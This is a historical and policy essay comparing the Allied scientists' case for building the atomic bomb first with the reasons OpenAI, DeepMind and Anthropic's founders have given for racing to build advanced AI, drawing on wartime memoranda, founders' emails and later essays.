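# The Manhattan Project as a precedent for AI companies that build dangerous technology to get there first

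## The atomic bomb project, the AI companies and what the comparison is for

The Manhattan Project was the secret programme through which the United States, with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Many of the scientists who proposed it and worked on it feared the weapon they were making, but they went ahead because they feared a German bomb more. Since 2010 a handful of companies have set out to build artificial intelligence (AI) that equals or surpasses human ability. The founders of three of them, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, have called that technology dangerous while defending their own part in building it. Their reasons resemble the wartime ones. They make the "better us first" argument, which holds that somebody will build the technology anyway, so it is safer for a more responsible group to build it first.

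### The bomb, 1938 to 1949

An atomic bomb draws its energy from fission, in which a neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom such as uranium. Splitting one nucleus releases very little energy by everyday standards. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) explains that to make a weapon, physicists had to scale the process up by more than 20 orders of magnitude, which they did by means of a chain reaction. Each fission releases more neutrons, and if on average more than one of them splits another nucleus, the number of fissions grows exponentially. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had this idea in 1933, five years before anyone knew of fission, and kept it quiet because he saw its military use.

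An atomic bomb can be made from either of two materials. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it takes enormous plants. Plutonium is made in a nuclear reactor and is easier to purify, but a plutonium bomb is much harder to design. The Americans pursued both.

All five major powers in the war worked on an atomic bomb, but on very different scales. Most of the dates below come from Ord and from the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022).

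| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn discovers fission in Germany; Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explain it within weeks |
| March–April 1939 | Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris publishes evidence that a chain reaction is possible; the German war office starts a secret project |
| August–October 1939 | Albert Einstein signs a letter of warning to President Roosevelt; Germany invades Poland; Washington sets up a small Uranium Committee |
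| 1940 | Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees in Britain, tell the British government that a bomb is feasible |
| October 1941 | Roosevelt approves an atomic programme |
| June 1942 | German leaders decide against a full-scale bomb effort |
| September 1942 | General Leslie Groves takes charge of the Manhattan Project, now a top wartime priority |
| December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction; Roosevelt gives final approval to build a bomb |
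| May 1945 | Germany surrenders |
| July 1945 | The project tests a plutonium bomb in New Mexico; Szilard and about 70 colleagues petition against using the weapon unless Japan has first refused to surrender |
| August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki; Japan surrenders |
| 1946 | The United States proposes international control of atomic energy (the Baruch Plan), without success; Congress creates a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to replace the project |
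| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |

The American effort took six and a half years to get from the discovery of fission to a working weapon, and it made little progress for half of that time. Ord counts about $15 million spent in the three years under the Uranium Committee and its successors, and more than a hundred times as much in the next three. His total to August 1945 is $1.83 billion, equal to nine days of American war spending. The often-quoted $2.2 billion includes spending to the end of 1946. Most of the money went on factories. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the uranium plants stood, received 60% and the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State received 20%, while Los Alamos, the laboratory where J. Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bombs, received about 4%.

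Figures for the workforce depend on whether they count the people employed at one time or everyone who ever worked on the project. The historian Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) cites a peak of 125,310 employees from a once-secret personnel report. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives 130,000, about the size of the American car industry's workforce. But turnover was high, averaging 20% a month among Hanford's construction workers, and Wellerstein estimates that 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945. Statements that it employed more than half a million, such as the one in the National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project*, are based on this cumulative count.

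Published estimates of the project's share of the economy differ by a factor of eight. Belfield gives 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP), a figure he took from Stine (2009), *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a report for the US Congress, where it means spending in the most expensive year as a share of that year's GDP. Ord also gives 0.4% for 1944, but elsewhere in the same report he writes that the programme at its peak was using about a two-thousandth of GDP, which is 0.05%. The smaller figure most likely compares one month's spending with a whole year's output. Stan Norris, commenting under Wellerstein's article, copied the monthly accounts from the official history, which show spending of $939 million in 1944 and $111 million in August, the most expensive month. American GDP that year was about $225 billion, so the year's spending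 was 0.42% of it and August's was 0.05%. The right figure for the peak year is 0.4%, and the whole programme to August 1945 cost about 0.75% of one year's GDP.

### The three companies

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and in 2023 merged it with its other main AI laboratory to form Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. OpenAI began in San Francisco in December 2015 as a non-profit whose founders included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. It added a for-profit arm in 2019. After a restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business and held about 26% of it, while Microsoft held about 27% and staff and other investors held the rest. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021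 after leaving OpenAI. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. Its investors include Amazon and Google.

All three are frontier AI companies, meaning they train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Their main products, known to the public as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are large language models. These are neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text and are then trained further to follow instructions, write software and carry out long tasks.

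Two terms describe where this work is heading. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans at nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that is "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", as the national security paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it. People use these terms loosely. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and Dario Amodei avoids the term and uses "powerful AI" instead.

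### Three uses of a precedent

People may bring up the Manhattan Project in arguments about AI for any of three purposes, and each requires a different degree of similarity between the two cases.

One use of the comparison is to argue that the builders of the bomb were right to go ahead, and that AI companies are right too because they are in the same position. The US Department of Energy wrote on X that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", a post reproduced in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* Altman had used the phrase "Manhattan Project" a decade earlier, in a 2015 email to Musk proposing the laboratory that became OpenAI. The department's post offers no argument, and readers who already think of the project as a triumph will hardly need one. The justification depends on two premises, that the wartime decision was right and that the present case resembles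 it in the respects that made it right. A difference in even one of those respects can be enough to invalidate the inference.

A prediction based on the Manhattan Project doesn't depend on whether the bomb was a good idea. In *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*, the research group Epoch AI estimated what a national AI programme could buy. It considered spending at the wartime project's peak rate of 0.4% of GDP, about $122 billion a year today, and at the roughly 0.8% that went to the space agency NASA at the height of the Apollo moon programme, about $244 billion. It calculated that three years of spending at the higher rate would let the government train a model with thousands of times the computation used for OpenAI's GPT-4, about two years ahead of the existing trend. The estimate depends on whether a government would again be willing to spend on that scale, and on getting the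 scale right, since 0.05% of GDP would give a budget of only about $15 billion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder forecast from the same history in the chapter on a government project in his *Situational Awareness*. He expected Washington to start asking "around 26/27 or so" whether it needed an AGI Manhattan Project.

Belfield treats the history as a warning. In his account, the scientists who pressed for a bomb believed they were racing Germany, which had in fact decided not to race, and the main effect of their work was to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) published much the same argument. Belfield worries that well-meaning people in AI will one day persuade themselves that there is an "AGI gap" and call for a race against an opponent who is not racing. This warning can hold despite many differences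 between bombs and software, because it relies only on the fact that able and sincere people misjudged a rival they could not see. Only evidence about present rivals can show whether anyone is making that mistake now. Others take a different warning from the same events. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), an opinion article published in Common Dreams on 4 December, argues that scientists have considerable influence over what happens to their work, and so a heavy moral and political responsibility for it.

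### How close the likeness has to be

The fullest survey of such comparisons is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by the peace and conflict researcher Hatz (2025). She searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, using pairs of keywords such as "arms control" and "artificial intelligence", and then checked the reference lists of what she found. She included 43 works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory.

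Hatz sorts comparisons between AI and nuclear technology into four groups, according to the problem each is meant to solve. The first covers the early development of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission to the failure of the Baruch Plan, and includes the Manhattan Project. The second concerns international security. Hendrycks and his co-authors, for instance, rework the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", under which states hold back from a bid for AI dominance because rivals would sabotage it. They also reject a government Manhattan Project for superintelligence, arguing that China would not wait for it to succeed. The third group proposes international bodies and treaties, many modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, though most of the scholars Hatz read think that model would transfer badly to software.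 The fourth, which Hatz finds the most optimistic, deals with safety regulation inside one country and borrows from the rules for nuclear power stations. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast on nuclear policy, also put governing AI at home ahead of international frameworks.

Hatz's central finding is that comparing AI with nuclear weapons is useful in three ways despite the differences between them. Critics often call nuclear weapons a poor guide because AI is a general-purpose technology, is developed by private companies, is hard to detect and changes quickly. Hatz accepts these differences. But she finds that the comparison supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for describing strategic rivalry. It also shows what is likely to fail, sometimes because of a difference between the two cases. Finally, it makes ambitious proposals thinkable, since serious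 people in the 1940s proposed handing atomic energy to an international authority.

This finding has two limits. Everyone in Hatz's sample had already chosen to learn from the nuclear case, and her criteria excluded general discussions of the analogy. The 43 works are therefore good evidence of what careful scholars can learn from the analogy, but poor evidence of how often it misleads people. More importantly for the "better us first" argument, justification is not one of her three functions. Using the bomb project to argue that AI companies are right requires a close likeness between the two, which the other uses do not.

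The political scientist Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Her examples come from government. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, well ahead of Aschenbrenner's date, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She thinks commentators have neglected three parts of the comparison: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing. She finds the comparison partly apt on command and control. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that may eventually harm millions, so in both cases too much rests on one person. But a missile does its damage directly, whereas a released model causes harm later, through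 the many people who use it, and there is no nuclear equivalent to giving the public a powerful capability that can be improved. She wants the US government to have time and room to deal with the dangers, which conflicts with a slogan about winning.

Hatz and Gibbons disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hatz defends scholars who spell out how the two cases differ, while Gibbons criticises officials whose slogans leave the differences out. Hatz even cites the officials' fondness for the analogy as a reason to keep examining it. In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Tooze (2026) complains more generally that people in uncertain times reach for stories whose endings they already know, and that these endings tend to console. As people remember it, the nuclear arms race was managed and the West won. Tooze's complaint fits the Energy Department's post very well but fits Belfield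 poorly, since his story of the bomb is about a mistake its makers came to regret.

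## Why the Allies said they must build the bomb first

The scientists who urged the Allies to work on an atomic bomb gave their reasons in a handful of short documents, most of them from 1939 to 1941. The reasons changed over those two years. The first scientists to write wanted some protection against a German bomb, while the people who persuaded Washington to pay for a project wanted to build a bomb before Germany did and to win the war.

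### The letter to Roosevelt

Leo Szilard drafted the most famous of these documents, and the far better known Albert Einstein signed it on 2 August 1939. Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, told the president that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium now looked probable and would release great amounts of power. He called a bomb "conceivable – though much less certain" and imagined it being carried into a port by boat, since it might be too heavy for an aircraft.

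Einstein mentioned Germany only in the last paragraph of his letter. He reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that scientists at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin were repeating some of the American work. He suggested that the two were connected, because the son of a senior German official worked at the institute. He did not claim that Germany had a bomb project, though one had begun that spring.

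Einstein asked only that Roosevelt appoint a trusted person, perhaps unofficially, to keep in touch with the physicists. This person would keep government departments informed, look for a secure supply of uranium ore and raise money for the university laboratories, partly from private donors. Einstein did not ask the government to build a bomb or argue that America needed to get one before Germany did.

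The economist Alexander Sachs brought the letter to Roosevelt in mid-October. Sachs recalled that the president understood the aim as stopping the Nazis from blowing America up. Roosevelt set up the Uranium Committee, which Ord describes as badly run and short of resources. Katja Grace's study of Szilard, summarised in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *New report*, found no sign that the committee caused the American work to speed up later. The work sped up because of arguments that came mainly from Britain.

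### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* began by arguing that a bomb was feasible. A lump of uranium-235 explodes once it exceeds a critical size, which Frisch and Peierls estimated at about one pound. The bomb would therefore keep the uranium in two or more smaller pieces until a mechanism brought them together quickly, and it would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite. Nobody had yet separated uranium-235 in quantity, but methods of separating isotopes existed, and Frisch and Peierls did not think the cost would be prohibitive.

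Frisch and Peierls wrote that no structure could withstand such a weapon. The wind would spread its radioactivity, so it would probably kill large numbers of civilians, which "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country".

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had no information that anyone in Germany had thought of making a bomb from separated uranium. But the underlying theory was all in print, and a separation plant need not be large enough to attract attention, so Germany could be building a bomb without Britain knowing. For clues, they suggested looking into activity at the Czechoslovak mines, German purchases of uranium abroad, and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented the best separation method. It was also quite possible that no German had thought of the bomb, so they asked the government to keep their paper secret.

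The Frisch-Peierls memorandum bases its conclusion on the assumption that Germany has the bomb or will have it. In that case, no shelter would protect people on a large scale, and the best reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". The memorandum therefore recommends that Britain start production as soon as possible, even if it never means to attack with the weapon. Separating enough uranium would take several months at best, so if Britain waited until it knew of a German bomb, it would have no answer to it during those months.

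The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* likens Frisch and Peierls's argument to the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Both rely on the threat of retaliation, but the doctrine also requires each side to be able to strike back after a surprise attack, which Frisch and Peierls did not discuss. Their argument also requires very little evidence about the enemy. By their reasoning, if a rival might be secretly building a weapon and there is no defence against it, that possibility is enough to justify starting.

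### The case for a weapon, 1941

The British government set up a scientific committee, code-named MAUD, to study the proposal. By its own account, the MAUD Committee (1941) began "with more skepticism than belief". Its *Report by M.A.U.D. Committee on the Use of Uranium for a Bomb*, completed in July 1941, concluded that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. It estimated that a plant costing around £5 million could make enough for three bombs a month, and that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943.

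The committee was recommending a weapon to be dropped. It described how a bomb might fall by parachute to give the aircraft time to escape, and it stressed the concentrated destruction, the effect on morale and the saving in bombers. It judged the scheme "likely to lead to decisive results in the war". The committee gave less weight to Germany, but noted that the Germans had gone to great trouble to obtain heavy water, a substance useful in some kinds of reactor, and that the British approach would probably occur to "any capable physicist".

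The committee also gave a reason that did not depend on Germany or any other particular enemy. It argued that even if the war ended before the bombs were ready, the effort would not be wasted unless every country disarmed, since no nation would want to be caught without such a weapon. James Chadwick, a committee member and the physicist who discovered the neutron, had already come to a similar view. In *The blast from an Atomic Bomb*, Brown writes that Chadwick realised that spring that a nuclear bomb was "not only possible – it was inevitable".

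American scientists were reaching similar conclusions. In May 1941 the physicist Arthur Compton, who led a review for the National Academy of Sciences, recommended six months of intensive work. He wrote in *Report of the Uranium Committee* that the country must not risk letting an enemy be first to put fission to military use. He expected a struggle of perhaps a decade or more, in which "it is important that we gain the lead", because the first nation's advantage would grow as it found more applications. Bombs, which he thought unlikely before 1945, were not yet his main focus. He also had in mind radioactive material scattered from aircraft and engines for submarines.

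Lyman Briggs, the head of the Uranium Committee, filed the MAUD report away without showing it to his scientists. Ord writes that Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied and took the results to Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley. According to the Atomic Archive history, the report also reminded the Americans that fission had been discovered in Nazi Germany and that much of a Berlin institute had been working on uranium since spring 1940.

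James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the government's leading scientific advisers, had wanted to shelve the project until after the war. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Moving Forward* (2014) quotes what he told its advocates in September 1941: "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first." This is the "better us first" argument. Because the alternative was Hitler, Conant did not need to explain why "we" were the safer owners.

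### Matching and priority

Frisch and Peierls argued for having the bomb so that Germany would not dare use one. Compton and Conant argued for having it before Germany did. The MAUD Committee wanted a weapon that would help win the war, whether or not Germany was working on one.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who began work on the bomb in Britain after Germany overran Poland, also first saw it as a way to match Germany. According to the biography *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), he reasoned that if Hitler could get the bomb, the only way to prevent him from using it was to have one too, but not use it. The evidence that the first scientists thought this way is good but limited, consisting mainly of one memorandum and one man's account. *“Always” the target?* (Makhijani, 1995), based partly on interviews with surviving scientists, describes the émigrés as united in believing that America had to get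 the bomb before Germany did.

Suppose Germany finishes its first bomb a month before Britain does. Britain has failed if its aim was to be first, but has mostly succeeded if its aim was to match Germany. If the German plant were like the one the MAUD Committee costed, it could make about three bombs in that month. As a guide to the damage from each, the committee used the 1917 explosion of a munitions ship at Halifax in Canada, which destroyed almost everything within three-quarters of a mile. Britain might lose the centres of three cities before it could threaten to do the same to Germany.

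It is uncertain whether Britain could have held out for that month, but American planners thought their own country could survive being second. Makhijani quotes an August 1943 report in which the Military Policy Committee, the small group that supervised the Manhattan Project, accepted that Germany might get a bomb first if the war dragged on. America might then have to "stand the first punishing blows" before it could destroy the enemy.

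Building a bomb purely as a deterrent, even one finished after Germany's, made sense only if Hitler could be deterred. Rotblat changed his mind about this after the war, and came to think Hitler would have used the weapon whatever the consequences. If that is right, a British bomb would have failed as a deterrent even if it had been ready a month before Germany's. The only useful bomb would then have been one dropped on Germany before the German bomb was ready, so the Allies would have had to finish first and be willing to strike first.

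In 1940 both arguments were reasons to hurry. Britain did not know how far Germany had got, so even a government that wanted only to match it had to build quickly. The arguments differ once a bomb exists, because wanting to match an enemy's bomb is no reason to drop one on a country that has none.

### How the aim changed

By the spring of 1942, the official case for building the bomb combined fear of Germany with the hope of a decisive weapon. In a March memo that Makhijani quotes, Roosevelt's chief science adviser, Vannevar Bush, told him that successful use "might be determining in the war effort" and that it would be "an exceedingly serious matter" if the enemy got the bomb first. Henry Stimson, the wartime secretary of war, later wrote in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1947) that the objective throughout was "to be the first to produce an atomic weapon and use it". He added that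 he had never heard any responsible member of the government suggest that it should not be used.

Stimson's article should be treated with some caution as evidence. *'The Rules of Civilized Warfare'* (Malloy, 2007) explains that McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, assembled it from drafts by people closely involved with the bomb, and that it headed off serious discussion of why cities had been the targets. But Bush's memo supports Stimson on the main point. Within two years of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, officials were discussing a bomb intended for use.

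Japan came into the planning in 1943. On 5 May the Military Policy Committee discussed where to use the first bomb, and the general view was that the best target would be a concentration of the Japanese fleet at Truk, a harbour in the Pacific. General Wilhelm Styer suggested Tokyo. Others answered that the bomb should be used where, if it failed to explode, it would sink in water too deep for easy salvage. The committee chose the Japanese because they were less likely than the Germans to learn from a dud.

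The choice of target was less settled than General Groves suggested in April 1945, when he told Stimson that it "is and was always expected to be Japan". Makhijani's 1995 article calls the discussion of May 1943 "a blue-sky exercise", held long before anyone knew when a bomb would be ready or which war would still be going on. The committee's reason for sparing Germany was fear of German physicists, and three months later it was still allowing for the possibility of a German bomb. Makhijani's *The Nuclear Road Not Taken* (2025) makes the stronger claim that Germany was "de-targeted" in May 1943, but one discussion is not enough evidence for that.

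Other evidence on whether Germany remained the target is mixed. Later in 1943 the project chose the B-29 to carry the bomb, though the air force never meant to use that plane in Europe. But Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop* reports Groves's claim, made in retirement, that Roosevelt was ready on 30 December 1944 to use the bomb on Germany. Neither Groves's nor Stimson's notes from that day mention targets. The scientists did not know of any change in target. Hans Bethe, who had run the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Makhijani that he was "amazed" by the 1943 minutes, because he had believed Germany was the first target until it surrendered.

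In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal* that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". In June 1945, the Interim Committee, which Stimson chaired, recommended using it on Japan as soon as possible and without prior warning, on a war plant with houses around it. Stimson argued that a great shock would force a surrender and save more lives than it cost, since the alternative was an invasion beginning on 1 November. Japan had no bomb for the Allies to match or forestall, and Rotblat told Makhijani that the scientists had never worried about a Japanese one.

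It is harder to date when the Soviet Union became a motive, because the country was an ally and officials had reason to be discreet. Rotblat recalled Groves saying at a Los Alamos dinner party in 1944 that the main reason for developing the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, but this rests on one man's memory. The agreement of September 1944 is firmer evidence. In it, Roosevelt and Churchill refused to tell the world about the bomb with a view to international control. They also ordered enquiries into the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had urged them to tell the world and who Roosevelt feared might alert the Soviets.

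In April 1945, Stimson told the new president, Harry Truman, that no other nation could reach America's position for some years, and that whether to share the weapon would become a primary question of foreign relations. On 22 July, days after the successful test in New Mexico, Churchill told Stimson that Truman, after reading the report on the test, had stood up to the Russians "in a most emphatic and decisive manner". Stimson recorded the remark in his diary, printed in the State Department's *Editor's Note*.

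These documents show that American leaders wanted to keep the bomb from the Soviets by late 1944 and recognized its diplomatic value by the summer of 1945, but not that these were their reasons for dropping it. The physicist Patrick Blackett argued in 1948 that they were, calling the bombings the first major operation of a cold diplomatic war with Russia, and historians have disputed the claim since. Malloy takes a middle position on the choice of cities, finding that the assumption that the target would be a city grew out of technical decisions at Los Alamos in 1943–44, and that a wish to use the bomb quickly, for both military and diplomatic reasons, overrode later doubts.

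### The moral case for building it

The case for starting is strongest when judged by what the scientists could know between 1940 and 1943. They were already in a total war, in which both sides bombed cities. Germany had conquered most of Europe, and many of the physicists had fled from it. In March 1940 it had not yet begun its systematic murder of the Jews, but by December 1942 the Allied governments were publicly condemning the murders. The Allies could not have trusted any agreement with such a government to keep it from building the bomb.

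They also had grounds for thinking that Germany could build a bomb. Fission had been discovered there, Werner Heisenberg and other leading physicists had stayed, and the country had uranium and an interest in heavy water. A writer in The New York Review of Books concludes that the Allied scientists had good reason to worry that the German programme was ahead. Their fear was sincere enough that in the summer of 1943 Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate and one of the project's leaders, urged Groves to warn the American public that an atomic attack was possible.

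The argument for building the bomb first rested on a comparison of two possible mistakes. If the Allies built a bomb and Germany did not, they would have wasted money and scientists' time. If only Germany built one, Hitler could have destroyed cities at will, and the Allies would have had no defense and no way to retaliate. By this reasoning, even a modest chance of the second outcome outweighed a near certainty of the first. Germany had given up a full-scale effort by mid-1942, but the Allies did not know that, so their reasoning did not change.

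The argument's weak point is its estimate of the harm from a false alarm. An unneeded bomb would still exist, and the people who had built it for protection would not decide what happened to it. Frisch and Peierls wrote that they did not feel competent to discuss the bomb's strategic value. In June 1945 the project's scientific advisers, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton, also said they had no special competence in the political and military problems it raised, but reported that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

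## The reasons OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic have given

The wartime scientists made their case within about two years, but the founders of the AI companies have made theirs over sixteen, in emails, interviews, essays and statements of purpose. These sources deserve different amounts of trust, because a private email shows what a founder told an ally, while a chief executive who publishes an essay is also addressing customers, recruits and regulators. The founders also differ in whom they feared and what they hoped to gain by being early.

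### DeepMind: a single team

Hassabis's reason for founding DeepMind did not depend on beating a rival to AGI. McDowell (2026), introducing a conversation with him at Stanford, quotes the two-step plan he took to investors in 2010, which was to "Solve intelligence" and then "Use it to solve everything else". Hassabis told the Stanford audience that he had meant building AGI and then using it on the big questions of science and medicine. He said he would have found some way to work on AI even if the company had failed.

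Hassabis did worry about how people would build AI, and he hoped that one group would do the work. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed him at length for the biography *The Infinity Machine*, writes that Hassabis thought a single project with no competitors, a "singleton", offered the best chance of safe AI. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the passage. Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to create safe superintelligence. Mallaby calls this a mixture of the Manhattan Project's camp in New Mexico and the secret space station in the science-fiction novel *Ender's Game*. The idea came up in conversation from time to time, so it was more a hope than a detailed proposal.

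Roosevelt's advisers wanted a bomb because they feared a competitor, a motive that Hassabis's version of the Manhattan Project leaves out. Hassabis wanted all the best people on one team so that there would be no competitor and the team could take as long as it needed. He feared a race, and being first mattered mainly because it meant having no competitor close behind.

The plan depended on every other able and ambitious person joining or standing aside, and they did not. Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google after turning down an offer from Musk, who did not have enough computers. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman later heard DeepMind's plans at a meeting of its safety board, then backed a competitor, OpenAI. Mallaby writes that believers in the single project saw the founding of OpenAI as "the Fall", and that Hassabis was also angry at what he took to be a double-cross. Hassabis told Mallaby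 "This is wartime" five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Hassabis has since described the race as a danger that DeepMind is caught in along with everyone else. In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wrote that the field was in an extremely intense commercial and geopolitical race and that progress was outrunning understanding. He was confident that researchers could deal with the technical risks, but only if they gave themselves "the time and space", which he said they were not doing. He proposed an American standards body, paid for mostly by the industry, that would test the strongest models before release and could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger grew. He hoped shared international standards would follow.

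Hassabis wanted international cooperation before the essay appeared. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), he said that cooperation between countries, companies and researchers during the last steps to AGI was what kept him awake at night. He has also argued that a pause by one company, or even by the whole West, would be no use unless the rest of the world agreed to some minimum standards. The standards body would give careful people time through agreement, which is part of what he once hoped to do with a single team.

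In the same interview, Hassabis came closer to the wartime reasoning. When Google bought DeepMind, he had obtained a pledge that its AI would not be used for military purposes. Google has since abandoned the pledge and sells services containing DeepMind's AI to armed forces, including those of the United States and Israel. Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised for the sake of building AGI, and he said he had not. He argued that the world had become more dangerous and that people could no longer assume democratic values would win. He also pointed to the spread of capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He thought DeepMind had a moral duty to help with cyber defence and biosecurity, and that this mattered to the West.

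Hassabis did not name a rival in that answer, but he had one in mind, and he wanted the West to win. He also gave up a promise to stay out of weapons work, one of the few concrete things that would have set DeepMind apart from another company building the same technology. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he gave a more technical reason for urgency, saying that within 18 months open-weight models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities. A company cannot prevent that danger by building AGI first, because anyone can run copies of those models.

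### OpenAI: someone other than Google

OpenAI's founders did begin with a rival in mind, Google, which had recently bought DeepMind. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints it.

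He then asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". He thought they could recruit many of the best 50 or so people and offer them start-up-style pay if the work succeeded. The technology would belong to the world through some kind of non-profit, and the project would comply with and aggressively support all regulation. Musk replied the same evening, "Probably worth a conversation".

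In his email, Altman makes the "better us first" argument in two sentences but doesn't explain why "us" is better. Conant didn't explain this in 1941 either, but his alternative was Hitler. Altman's alternative was Google, whose AI laboratory, DeepMind, had a safety board and a founder who also feared the technology, so his preference needed an explanation.

Mallaby gives one reason in a talk recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*. He says Altman and Musk argued that AI should be open and shared with everybody, not controlled by a profit-making company. Altman told Musk something similar a month after his first email. The mission would be to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, which seemed to him the safest version of the future. He therefore wanted to be first in order to decide who would have the technology afterwards.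 He thought that whoever built AI would have a say in this, which the wartime scientists almost entirely lacked.

Musk's reasons were more mixed. He disliked the attitude of Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called it "speciesist" to worry that AI might replace humanity. But Mallaby also writes that Musk was bitter at having failed to buy DeepMind, and that if he could not build AI himself he wanted nobody to do so. That is a biographer's judgement, and it does not show that Musk's worry about Google was insincere. The LessWrong reviewer concludes more broadly from the book that Altman and Musk started the race for reasons that had nothing to do with China. The available emails support this, because everyone the founders feared in them was in London or California.

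In September 2017 OpenAI's founders used this argument against one another while negotiating the structure of a new company. Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman, on behalf of himself and Brockman, that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". He and Brockman shared Musk's worry that Hassabis might create such a dictatorship, but the proposed structure would have given Musk a way to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them that he did not want that control in the end. Sutskever replied that he might decide to keep it once the company was making real progress, and that it would be foolish to design a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

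Sutskever and Brockman could not fully trust Altman's judgement either, because they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay, and Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit structure.

This exchange is the best early evidence of how OpenAI's founders meant to make it a safer builder than Google. They did not think good intentions were enough, even their own, so they looked to rules about who could control the company to keep it safe. Frisch and Peierls had left the corresponding question about the bomb to the British government. The non-profit that Altman proposed as the owner of OpenAI's technology still controls the business but now holds only about a quarter of it.

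In the charter it published in April 2018, OpenAI said its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and that its main duty was to humanity rather than to investors or staff. It would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve the same result. It promised to avoid uses of AGI that harm people or unduly concentrate power. It also promised that if a careful project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. The charter does not name Google or any other rival.

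On paper, OpenAI had given up the claim that it must be first. It still insisted on staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because it thought policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough to address AGI's effects on society. This reason is harder for a company to outgrow than the one Altman gave in 2015. A race with Google ends when someone wins, but a company that wants influence has a reason to stay near the front for as long as AI keeps advancing.

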